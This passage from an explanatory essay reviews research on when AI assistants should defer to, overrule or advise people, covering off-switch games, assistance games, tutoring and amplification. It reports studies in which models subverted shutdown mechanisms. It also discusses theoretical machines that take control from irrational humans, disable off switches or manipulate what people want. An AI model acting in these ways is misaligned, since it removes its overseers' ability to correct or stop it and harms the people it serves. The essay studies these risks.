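Here q′(U) measures how quickly she becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises. The first term, the benefit of her knowledge, grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she pressed the switch at random.

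With μ = 10, σ = 1 and a temperature of 10 in the noisily rational model, the toddler would stop the car about 27 percent of the time. The first term is then about 0.02 and the second about 2.7, so the car should not hand over the decision. For an adult with a temperature of 1 and a car whose estimate is much less certain (σ = 10), the terms are about 2.4 and 1.6, so waiting is worth 0.8 more than acting.

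Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the result to any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes. The value of asking depends on how likely the action is to help, how much it would help or harm, and how often the person would answer wrongly in each case. If e₁ is the chance that she refuses an action that would help and e₂ is the chance that she allows one that would harm, then

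value of asking = P(helps) × (1 − e₁) × average gain − P(harms) × e₂ × average loss

If we put in the numbers for the corridor and set e₁ and e₂ both equal to e, we get 4 − 6e again. Keeping the two error rates separate will matter for people whose mistakes are systematic.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that Wängberg and colleagues describe an irrational person as someone who sometimes tries to do as badly as possible. In their version, the person has trouble telling similar options apart, and the robot learns what she wants from her past choices. They reach much the same conclusion, that a robot certain of what such a person wants never does best by deferring to her, while an uncertain robot sometimes does.

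They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that reduced these choices to a single best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred to the person. This matters because many machine learning systems produce such estimates. But the simulated person's mistakes were random, so the simulations don't show what happens when someone makes the same mistake each time.

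### When leaving someone alone counts as overriding her

So far, overruling has meant acting against a choice or an order. Armstrong and Mindermann propose a broader definition. Given an account of a person's planner and reward function, a machine overrides that reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their own behavior leads to high regret.

The definition is meant to identify manipulation. A system might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the product and conclude that they like it. The definition lets an observer reject that conclusion. If the purchases serve people's original goals badly, the advertisements have overridden those goals, whereas informative advertisements would have helped people pursue them.

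But regret compares what happened with the best the machine could have brought about, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this leaves no neutral option. A machine that could make someone perfectly rational but doesn't also overrides her. If the woman with the apple is short-sighted, a robot that leaves her alone overrides her, with a regret of 8. Carrying her to the cake also overrides her if she hates the corridor, with a regret of 4. A robot that doesn't know whether she is short-sighted or hates the corridor can't be sure of not overriding her.

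Their model of the machine's incentives is more worrying. The machine can replace a person's behavior with the best possible behavior for any goal it chooses. If a person scores 6 out of a possible 10 through her own choices, the machine can gain 4 by taking over and pursuing her goal perfectly. They conclude that the machine that best serves people's goals "would take control away from an irrational human".

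The machine might even do this to someone who makes no mistakes. It could make her crave a harmless snack that it can supply all day. Suppose it assigns a 1 percent probability that satisfying this craving would then be what she really wants, which would be worth 500 to her. Otherwise, the change leaves her worse off by 2. The expected gain is 0.01 × 500 − 0.99 × 2, or about 3, so the machine goes ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile.

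The definition is too broad for everyday use. Under it, a chess teacher who lets a pupil lose a game so the pupil can learn from it could be overriding the pupil's wish to win, and so could a stranger who keeps quiet about a better restaurant. Most people would distinguish between failing to help someone and taking control of them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". But the definition can't simply be dropped, because a car that lets a toddler take the wheel has not stayed neutral.

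### Keeping the machine unsure

One reply is that the machine should remain uncertain about its model of the person's limits and treat short-sightedness as one of several possible explanations for the person's behavior.

This helps, but only partly. The robot in the corridor example was uncertain, giving equal probability to both explanations, but it would still have carried her if it had been unable to ask, since one half is more than one third. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to seek more information, but it prevents overruling only if that information is available or the possible loss is large enough.

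Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their model, the person's use of the off switch is the robot's only evidence about what she wants. A robot with other sources of evidence might disable the switch, learn what she wants from those sources and then decide for itself.

The machine can also be uncertain only between explanations that its model contains. The advice of Milli and colleagues to include too many features helps here, because a robot that can represent a dislike of corridors will at least consider it. Their extra features did no lasting harm because the robot could eventually learn from the simulated orders that they were irrelevant, but it can never learn from the woman's choices whether the corridor matters to her. And a model with enough features can explain every mistake as a preference, which would make the robot perfectly obedient and therefore no better than a person.

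Too much uncertainty is also a problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot made more uncertain than its evidence justified was more willing to accept correction but less useful. It lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from, and a machine that helps run a company would have far more actions available than one that fetches cakes.

### Obeying by default

Another reply is that a machine should obey unless it has a very strong reason not to. Milli and colleagues support this for the near future, and suggest that a robot could begin by obeying every order and gradually act on its own judgment more often. If its model were correct, the robot would still get the full advantage of using its own judgment in the long run.

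A designer could also penalize the robot for overruling people. With a penalty of 5 each time, it will carry the woman only if 12p − 4 > 5, which raises the threshold for p from 1/3 to 3/4. The higher threshold would protect her from a robot that was merely guessing, but a short-sighted woman would miss more cakes.

A large enough imagined benefit can outweigh any fixed penalty. If the robot thought she stood to gain 1,000, a penalty of 5 would hardly matter. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose that an instruction to shut down should have lexical priority, meaning that no amount of value from other tasks can outweigh it. The robot would consider only options that respect the instruction, then choose the most useful of them.

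Lexical priority removes the robot's reason to calculate whether a person is competent to stop it, so it would also make a car obey a toddler. It works better for a single order, such as shutting down, than for every order a person gives. If the robot stops, the woman is usually no worse off than she would have been without it, except in cases such as a car stopping in the middle of a motorway. But if the robot had to obey every order, it could never correct her mistakes.

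### Asking the right question

The most natural reply is that the machine should ask. The table shows how much asking is worth in the corridor example. Values are relative to leaving her with the apple, and the last column assumes she is equally likely to answer wrongly whichever kind of person she is.

| Probability that she is short-sighted | Carrying her without asking | Asking, if she always answers correctly | Error rate above which asking is worse |
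|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 2.7 | 50% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| 3/4 | 5 | 6 | 14% |
| 9/10 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 5% |
| 99/100 | 7.88 | 7.92 | 0.5% |

The more confident the robot is, the less it gains from her answer and the less often she can be wrong before asking does more harm than good. At 90 percent confidence, a correct answer adds only 0.4, so if she loses 0.5 by being interrupted, the robot should not ask. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty avoids supervision even if the person is rational. They conclude that someone who wants to remain the supervisor should not penalize the robot for contacting her.

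A robot that is too confident in its model of a person's cognitive limits is more likely to overrule that person and less likely to check whether it should.

The table also assumes that her errors are random. Suppose the robot asks, "Shall I carry you into the corridor?" The short-sighted woman says no because she sees an empty corridor, and the woman who hates corridors also says no. In the formula from Wängberg and colleagues, e₁ is then 1 and e₂ is 0, so asking is worth nothing, which at even odds is 2 less than carrying her without asking. The robot can predict that either woman will refuse, so it has no reason to respect the refusal.

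A much better question is "There is a cake at the end of the corridor. Is it worth the walk?" Telling her about the cake lets the robot distinguish the two women, as before. But the robot has to know what she is missing and be able to tell her in a form she can use, which is much harder when the proposal is too complicated for her to evaluate.

Questions can also make a person look more limited than she is. Benavoli and colleagues consider someone who cares about two things that have no common scale and has to pick one of two options. She might choose differently each time she is asked. A robot that assumes she has a single reward function would interpret this as unreliability and have more reason to overrule her. Letting her answer that she can't compare the options would avoid that mistake.

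### Correcting a machine by acting

People don't always wait for a question. They may try to correct a machine through what they do next, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that this can be impossible even in a simple task. (A corrigible machine is one that people can correct.)

In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have stacked two blocks. One shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one.

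An ordinary IRL robot assumes that she places blocks as though she were working alone. If she wants the shape with two side blocks, she has to place hers at the side. If she wants the other shape, either position is equally good. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely under the first goal, and a robot that initially gave that goal a probability of b will raise it to

2b / (1 + b)

If b was 25 percent, it rises only to 40 percent. The robot still rates the other shape as more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong one. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its own at the side and also completed the wrong shape. Whenever b starts below 1/3, she cannot get the shape she wants. Making her more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes she plays perfectly.

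Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that she chooses her move partly to inform it. A block at the side then signals the first shape, and a block on top signals the second. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot learns the right goal from one move, whatever it believed before. This works in tasks where every goal has its own signal and signaling takes no extra effort.

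With this solution, though, the person has to think about how the robot will interpret her as well as plan the shape. Someone who wants the second shape and ignores the robot might place her block at the side, since that is a good place for it. The robot would take this as a signal for the first shape and build the wrong one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more to what they do. They tested it only in calculations with idealized players, so it is unclear how well people with limited foresight would manage.

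### What OpenAI and Microsoft ask of their models

AI companies now publish rules about when their models should follow instructions. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions, and that they should use judgment in situations the instructions don't cover "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

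Using judgment about something an order doesn't cover is different from overruling the order, but the boundary is not always clear. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. A model that learns about someone this way will sometimes have evidence that her latest instruction doesn't serve her goals.

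Several parts of the Spec limit what the model may do with that evidence. One of its five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That favors telling the woman about the cake over carrying her to it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the new version also adds a principle of cooperating when people monitor, correct or stop a model.

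*Our approach to the model spec* explains that OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. This reason for obedience doesn't depend on people being right. The theorem of Milli and colleagues doesn't refute it, because it accepts that obedience will sometimes produce a worse outcome.

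Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that several considerations already support the answers in many of the added examples, so these examples don't show what a model should do in hard cases. The woman in the corridor would be a hard case, because respecting her choice and giving her what she wants may require opposite actions.

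Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models on September 14, 2026. The 37-page document is about keeping people in control, and Microsoft intends to use it in developing models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) links the code to growing concern in the industry about controlling future AI.

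Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several earlier models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over a user's instructions.

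A chain of command also handles the toddler differently from the off-switch game. Under OpenAI's rules, developers direct an application within the company's limits, and users direct it within the developers' limits. A carmaker could therefore decide in advance that adults can stop the car but young children can't. The car would not have to estimate how well each passenger reasons, and an adult could stop it even if the car calculated that stopping was a mistake.

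## Assistance as supplying the computation a person lacks

A car that always obeys an adult's order to stop will sometimes stop when it should have kept going. Besides obeying or overruling a bad order, a machine can supply the computation the person lacks and leave the goal and the decision to her. It can search through more options, keep track of what she would forget, or work out what each choice would lead to.

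How much the machine must know about a person's limits depends on how it helps. It could act alongside her, advise her, train her to plan better, or help her think a question through.

### The assistance game

Researchers model this kind of cooperation as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the game starts with a random draw of a state and a set of numbers θ, which describe what the person wants and which only she sees. In each round t, she takes an action aₜ and the machine takes an action bₜ. Together, these actions determine the probability of each next state, and both players receive the reward R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ).

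Her policy π_H depends on the current state and on θ. The machine's policy π_M depends on everything that has happened so far, but not on θ. Their joint score is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted:

J(π_H, π_M) = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ)]

The machine's best response to π_H is the policy π_M that makes J as large as possible.

Standard IRL infers a goal and then acts on it. In an assistance game the machine does both at once, so it can put off a risky step until it knows more, or start with work that any goal would require. It still needs a model of the person, because the definition of an assistance game does not require her to plan well. If she is short-sighted, her policy π_H is too, and a machine that assumes the wrong π_H will misinterpret her actions just as an IRL learner would.

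Even with two ideal players, finding the best pair of policies is hard. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for players who repeat the game many times. In the long run, the players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what they would have earned with the best fixed pair of policies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless some problems that computer scientists believe are intractable turn out to be easy.

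The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm as well. In every round, she has to compute a good pair of policies from all her past preferences and then follow her policy from that pair. A computer could do this quickly, but a person who needs help because she can't plan far ahead could not.

### Acting alongside people

Laidlaw and colleagues set their assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The person sees a house to build in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, while the machine sees only her actions. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each incorrect one. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

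A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The researchers' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate possible futures, as a chess program does, and picks the action that leads to the best ones.

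The assistant was trained with simulated people, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to decide how those people should behave. They compared three kinds of models of human behavior, eight models in all.

| Model of the person | Share of the house it builds alone in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Near-optimal, trained to earn as much reward as possible | 99 to 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 30 to 41% |
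| Imitation combined with search | 66 to 75% |
| Real people | 80% |

The near-optimal models also predicted people's actions badly. When paired with the full range of simulated people, assistants that had practiced with these models performed worst, and those that had practiced with the combined models performed best. This supports Christiano's view that a machine needs information about how people fall short. But the combined models contained no explicit account of short-sightedness, forgetting or any other limit. They learned people's habits from just 18 recorded sessions with five players, and search made up for some of the errors in imitation.

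Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, then removed the rest of the extra blocks after the player broke one.

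The players could see the finished house as a transparent outline over the game, so they had little planning to do. People building alone completed 95 percent of the house within 20 minutes. The assistant saved players labor, which is useful, but the study did not test whether it could help people reach a goal they couldn't reach alone.

The shared reward also affects whether the person stays in control. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. This slightly improved the standard method's poor results, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might then have a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

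### Hints and advice

A machine can also leave all the actions to the person and only tell her what it has worked out. Jacob and colleagues, whose method infers how far ahead people search, raise the possibility of using the result to choose a hint. In their illustration, someone prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange one is hard to find. A machine that had inferred both her preference and her search budget could tell her to start by moving right.

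The size of the budget determines how much help she needs. Suppose a cake is five steps away and she looks three steps ahead. If the machine guides her for two steps, she will see the cake and go the rest of the way on her own. If the machine underestimates her foresight at one step, it will guide her for four steps, which might annoy her but would still get her the cake. If it overestimates her foresight at five steps, it will give no guidance, and she will never find the cake. Underestimating people's foresight therefore does less harm than overestimating it when a machine only gives hints, but is the more dangerous mistake when the machine can overrule them.

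She also has to take the hint. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, model how a person responds to advice. She first chooses an action a herself, then switches to the recommended action a′ with probability

P(switch) = exp(β(Q̂(a′) − Q̂(a))) / (1 + exp(β(Q̂(a′) − Q̂(a))))

Q̂ is the value of an action as a person sees it, biases included, and β measures how reliably she picks the option that looks better to her. The woman who looks one step ahead has chosen an apple worth 2. If the machine just advises her to walk down the corridor, the corridor looks worthless to her, and with β = 1 she follows the advice only 12 percent of the time. If it tells her there is a cake worth 10 at the end, she goes more than 99.9 percent of the time.

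De Peuter and Kaski tested only advice that recommends an action without giving a reason. Their assistant starts with no information about what the person wants or how she is biased, and infers both from her responses. In one test, simulated people planned a day trip by choosing among 100 places to visit. About half of them refused to consider adding any place more than 500 meters from their current route. An assistant that had inferred this habit could get around it, for example by suggesting a cafe halfway to a museum 900 meters away before suggesting the museum itself.

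The assistant's advice produced significantly better trips than any of the comparison methods once the person had made 18 choices. Versions that assumed everyone or nobody had this habit performed worse than the version that inferred it for each person.

In the other test, simulated shopkeepers who over- or underestimated demand decided how much of three products to make. The table shows their average reward over 50 rounds.

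| Help | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Machine watches, infers the goal and bias, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Machine gives advice or acts, as it sees fit | 175.0 |
| Machine only gives advice | 185.5 |
| Machine knows the true goal and takes over | 187.6 |

Advice alone closed about 97 percent of the gap between no help and a machine that knew the goal from the start. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to the fact that people can ignore bad suggestions, whereas a bad action by the machine takes effect at once.

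These results are encouraging but optimistic, because the simulated people made decisions by the same formula that the assistant assumed. The assistant only had to work out the formula's settings for each person. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test what happens when the formula itself is wrong, as it probably would be for real people.

### Teaching people to plan

Experiments with real people provide better evidence that a machine can improve planning. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built an automated tutor around a simple game. The player moves a spider from the center of a web to its edge in three moves and collects a reward at each stop. The rewards start hidden, and the player pays $1 for each one they reveal. The order in which players reveal the rewards shows how they plan.

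Rewards range from −4 to +4 at the first stop and from −8 to +8 at the second, but are ±24 or ±48 at the third. The best strategy is therefore to look at the final stops first. A path that ends in +48 is worth at least 48 − 12 = 36, and a path that ends in +24 is worth at most 24 + 12 = 36. As soon as a player finds a +48, she can stop looking and go there.

The tutor calculates how valuable each possible next look would be, taking its cost into account. It then scores the player's choice by

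loss = value of the best next look − value of the look she chose

After a poor choice, the tutor makes her wait and highlights where she should have looked. The table compares people who practiced with the tutor to people who practiced without feedback. A score of 0 corresponds to choosing paths at random, and 100 to the best strategy or a close approximation. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations.

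| Test | With the tutor | Without feedback | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game, straight after practice | 94.4 | 77.0 | 0.59 |
| Longer game about planning flights | 74.6 | 57.5 | 0.44 |
| Flight game, 24 hours after practice | 81.2 | 57.6 | 0.69 |
| Game where early and late rewards are equally large, with a tutor for that game | 77.2 | 59.0 | 0.61 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 52.2 | 43.9 | 0.18 |

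Telling people which move they should have made did not help them in the original game. They scored 73.5, slightly less than people who had no feedback. In a separate experiment, neither the waiting time nor the highlighted answer had a significant effect alone, but together they raised scores from 75.8 to 87.5.

In the games where late rewards were largest, people improved through a single habit, planning backward from the end. After practice with the tutor, they did this in 98 percent of the original games, compared with 66 percent without feedback. They also did it in a game where it had no particular advantage, so they had not learned to recognize when it was useful. The effect on the road trip was small, and Callaway and colleagues think even that is probably an upper limit on what would carry over to real life, because both tasks were part of the same experiment.

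To build such a tutor, researchers need to know which planning steps people can take, what each step costs and how rewards are distributed. They don't need to infer anyone's goal, because the game sets it.

### Bringing distant consequences closer

Instead of teaching people to look further ahead, a machine can rearrange a choice so that they don't have to. Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder (2020), in *Optimal to-do list gamification*, attach points to each task on a list to show how valuable it is in the long run. A standard way of setting such points, called reward shaping, is

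points(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

Here V is the value of a state to someone who plans perfectly. The best action always earns 0 points, and every other action earns less. If the woman with the apple starts where she could reach a cake worth 10, taking the apple earns 2 − 10 = −8 points and the first step down the corridor earns 0 + 10 − 10 = 0, so she can now find the cake by looking one step ahead.

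Someone who looks further ahead and adds up the points will also choose the best action, so the machine does not need to model how far ahead she looks. The tutor's loss is the negative of the same quantity, applied to planning steps instead of game moves.

But the machine needs the right V, which depends on having the right goal. If the points undervalue a woman's time with her children, they would lead her astray more effectively than her own short-sightedness. Calculating V also takes a lot of computation. Stojcheski and colleagues found that standard methods quickly become impractical as the number of projects and tasks grows, and developed a faster method that can handle task lists of realistic length.

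*Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports four increasingly realistic experiments that tested its approach to improving everyday decisions. The results suggest that the approach can help people decide better and faster, procrastinate less and finish their work on time.

### Defining the goal by what a person would conclude

Points and advice serve a goal that the person already has. For harder cases, Christiano proposed a process called amplification. Instead of looking for the goal that best explains a person's mistakes, it asks what she would conclude if she had much more time to think and a great deal of help. It works roughly as follows:

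1. The person receives a hard question, such as which of two plans for a city is better, and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. AI assistants, trained to answer as she would, answer the smaller questions.
3. She combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train a new assistant to give the answer she reached with help, and the process starts again with this better assistant.

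If she asks ten smaller questions each time, an answer after four rounds draws on about 10,000 (10⁴) short pieces of thinking. Each piece may cover only one step of a plan, but together they can cover many more steps than she could work through alone.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested a version of this in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Their system learned to solve problems such as finding where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle many times. To locate the item after 64 shuffles, the system can find where it is after 32, then where 32 more would take it. The system learned without being given the correct answers to the hard questions. But a simple program took the person's place, and each problem had one right answer, so the test showed little about what people want.

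In amplification, the assistants imitate the person, mistakes included, and the extra thinking is supposed to correct those mistakes. The method needs no separate error model because it does not try to distinguish her mistakes from her goal in advance.

Whether extra computation corrects a person's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose an answer relies on 100 steps, each right 99 percent of the time. If a single mistake spoils the answer, the answer will be right only 37 percent of the time. If three assistants check each step independently and the majority wins, this rises to about 97 percent. But a majority vote won't correct a bias that all the assistants share with the person. She would have to notice the bias when she thinks about the problem from another angle.

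Designers also have to decide how long she thinks, who helps her and which questions she can ask. Those decisions partly serve as an error model, because they determine which of her conclusions count as better than her first thoughts. Even unlimited thinking may not lead to a single answer, as Infante and colleagues argued about the man choosing between cake and fruit.

The table compares what each kind of help requires.

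| Form of help | What the machine must know about the person's limits | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alongside her | How she tends to act, with no explicit list of limits | 16 people building in Minecraft |
| Hints and advice | How far she plans and which advice she will reject | Simulated people |
| Training | Which planning steps people take and what they cost | Experiments with people, with a small effect on an unfamiliar task |
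| Points | Nothing about how far she looks ahead, but it needs the right goal | Four increasingly realistic experiments |
| Amplification | Nothing explicit, but more thinking must correct her mistakes | Problems with known answers, with a program in place of the person |

### When a person can't judge the plan

A person who is too limited to find a good plan may also be too limited to recognize one. For example, a programmer might reject a complete rewrite that would greatly improve her code, because checking it would take her a week, and accept a smaller fix that she can check in five minutes.

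Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, built a model of this problem. A machine proposes a change, and the person accepts it with probability

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)]))

ΔV is how much better off the change would make her, and d is how far it is from the current state. The function g(d) describes how the effort of evaluating a change grows with distance, ρ is how much this effort puts her off, and κ is how decisively she responds. She is more likely to accept the change than reject it when ΔV exceeds ρ g(d).

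In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the benefit of a change equals its distance, effort grows with the square of the distance, ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. The table shows the results for five proposals. The average gain is the benefit multiplied by the chance that she accepts. The last column is the Fisher information, which measures how much her response reveals about ρ.

| Distance and benefit | Penalty for effort | Chance she accepts | Average gain | Information about ρ |
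|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 0.55 | 12.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.8% | 0.07 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 0.06% | 0.003 | 0.3 |

A machine should propose a change at distance 2 to get the largest immediate gain. It would learn the most about how hard she finds it to evaluate changes by proposing one at distance 3, which she will probably reject.

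For example, a person whose ρ is 0.4 and one whose ρ is 0.6 accept a proposal at distance 1 with probabilities of 65 and 60 percent, so the machine learns little from the answer about which of them it is dealing with. The probabilities differ more at distance 2, where they are 60 and 40 percent, and at distance 3, where they are 35 and 8 percent. At distance 4 almost everybody refuses, so the machine again learns little.

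The formula for the information is

I = κ² g(d)² × P(accept) × P(reject)

The product of the two probabilities is largest when she is equally likely to accept or reject. At that point, slightly increasing the distance barely reduces the product, but g(d)² is still growing, so the information increases. Zhu and colleagues prove that she is always more likely to reject the most informative proposal than to accept it, as long as the effort of evaluating keeps growing with distance and eventually far outpaces the benefit.

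A rejection is still ambiguous. In the example, she is equally likely to accept the change at distance 3 and a change that takes no effort to judge but leaves her 1.5 worse off. The machine has to try proposals at different distances to find out whether she disliked the change or could not evaluate it.

### What the simulations found

Zhu and colleagues tested these ideas only on simulated people. In one task, the assistant had five proposals in which to guide a person along a corridor and down the one of four branches she preferred, without being told which it was. In the other, she preferred one of two goals, and the assistant had two proposals. It could propose a goal immediately, or first propose a small step towards one to see how she reacted. The table shows how often she reached her preferred goal when changes were hard to evaluate.

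| Assistant | Corridor with branches | Two goals |
|---|---|---|
| Plans one proposal ahead | 21.5% | 55% |
| Plans two ahead but ignores what it would learn from her first answer | 76.5% | 55.5% |
| Plans two ahead and takes that into account | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Already knows her preferences and limits | 99% | 99.5% |

Planning for what an answer would reveal clearly helped in the two-goals task, which was designed to reward such planning. In the corridor task, a simpler assistant that didn't consider what answers would reveal did much better than one that did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the corridor is a poor test of the idea because answers to ordinary proposals there are already informative. That may explain why planning to learn added little, but not why the simpler assistant succeeded so much more often.

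The corridor results support making proposals that a person can evaluate. Assistants that planned only one proposal ahead kept suggesting the far end of a branch, and the simulated people nearly always refused. The assistant that also planned for what it would learn made shorter suggestions, and in one example it led a person to her goal in two steps. When changes were easier to evaluate, this assistant had no advantage.

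Stepping stones work in this task because every step down the right branch makes the person better off. Many good plans make a person worse off at first. Someone who retrains as a nurse may be poorer and more tired for three years before her life improves, so following a proposal to do only the first year would leave her worse off.

The model also covers only one way of judging poorly. Effort can make a person reject a good change, but it never makes a bad change look attractive. The short-sighted woman who preferred a benefit of 3 now and a loss of 10 later would accept a harmful plan. De Peuter and Kaski's formula can represent her because it uses values as she sees them. With β = 1, she would switch from a better plan that offers only 1 now to the harmful plan 88 percent of the time. Leaving the decision to her protects her from a machine's mistakes only when she can recognize them.

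### Help that changes what people want

Extra reasoning can also change a person's goal. A woman who wants a quiet life might want to run for mayor after a week of long conversations with an assistant. She may have discovered an ambition she had never examined, or the assistant may have talked her into it.

AI systems are persuasive enough for this to be a concern. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that they can be more persuasive than even experts at persuasion. When someone changes her mind after talking to one, the change alone doesn't show whether she learned something important or gave in to pressure.

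This objection is most serious for amplification, because there the person's conclusion defines the goal. If her helpers can lead her to any conclusion, they can set the goal. Assistance games avoid the problem only by assumption. The standard version fixes θ at the start, so the machine gains nothing by changing the person's mind. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let her preferences change from round to round, but fix the whole sequence in advance so that the machine can't influence it. They also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when preferences may depend on earlier rounds.

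De Peuter and Kaski also warn that a machine with an accurate model of a person's biases could exploit those biases to weaken her control. An assistant that knows how to work around her reluctance to change a route could use the same knowledge to steer her towards a shop that paid for the visit.

One reply is that useful information is supposed to change what people want to do. A woman who learns that there is cake down the corridor wants to walk there, and few people would call that manipulation. Designers could limit an assistant to facts, calculations and likely consequences, which a person can often check, and keep it from arguing for a conclusion. They could also give similar people assistants that start from opposite positions. If the people reach the same conclusion, the assistants probably did not decide it for them. This test would miss a bias that all the assistants share, and even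 a list of true facts can mislead by what it leaves out.

### Help that people turn down

People who are free to refuse help will sometimes refuse help that would have served them well. In De Peuter and Kaski's study, day trips improved when the assistant could also change the plan directly, partly because it no longer had to persuade people who refused to look more than 500 meters from their route. But people then could not stop the assistant when it made a bad change.

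How much people lose by keeping the decision varies a great deal. The simulated shopkeepers who received only advice earned about 2 points less than a machine that knew their goals perfectly would have earned for them. But a real machine would have to infer their goals before taking over, and the shopkeepers earned about 20 points more than that kind of machine would have earned for them.

A refusal can also improve later help if the machine treats it as evidence that its proposal was too hard to evaluate and tries a smaller one, but this doesn't help someone who had only one chance to accept.

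People can also decide in advance where they don't need a veto. A baker might let a machine order flour without asking her, but keep the final say over what the bakery sells. If the machine orders too much flour, she can take the job back the following week, but she should be slower to let it sign a ten-year lease, which is harder to undo.
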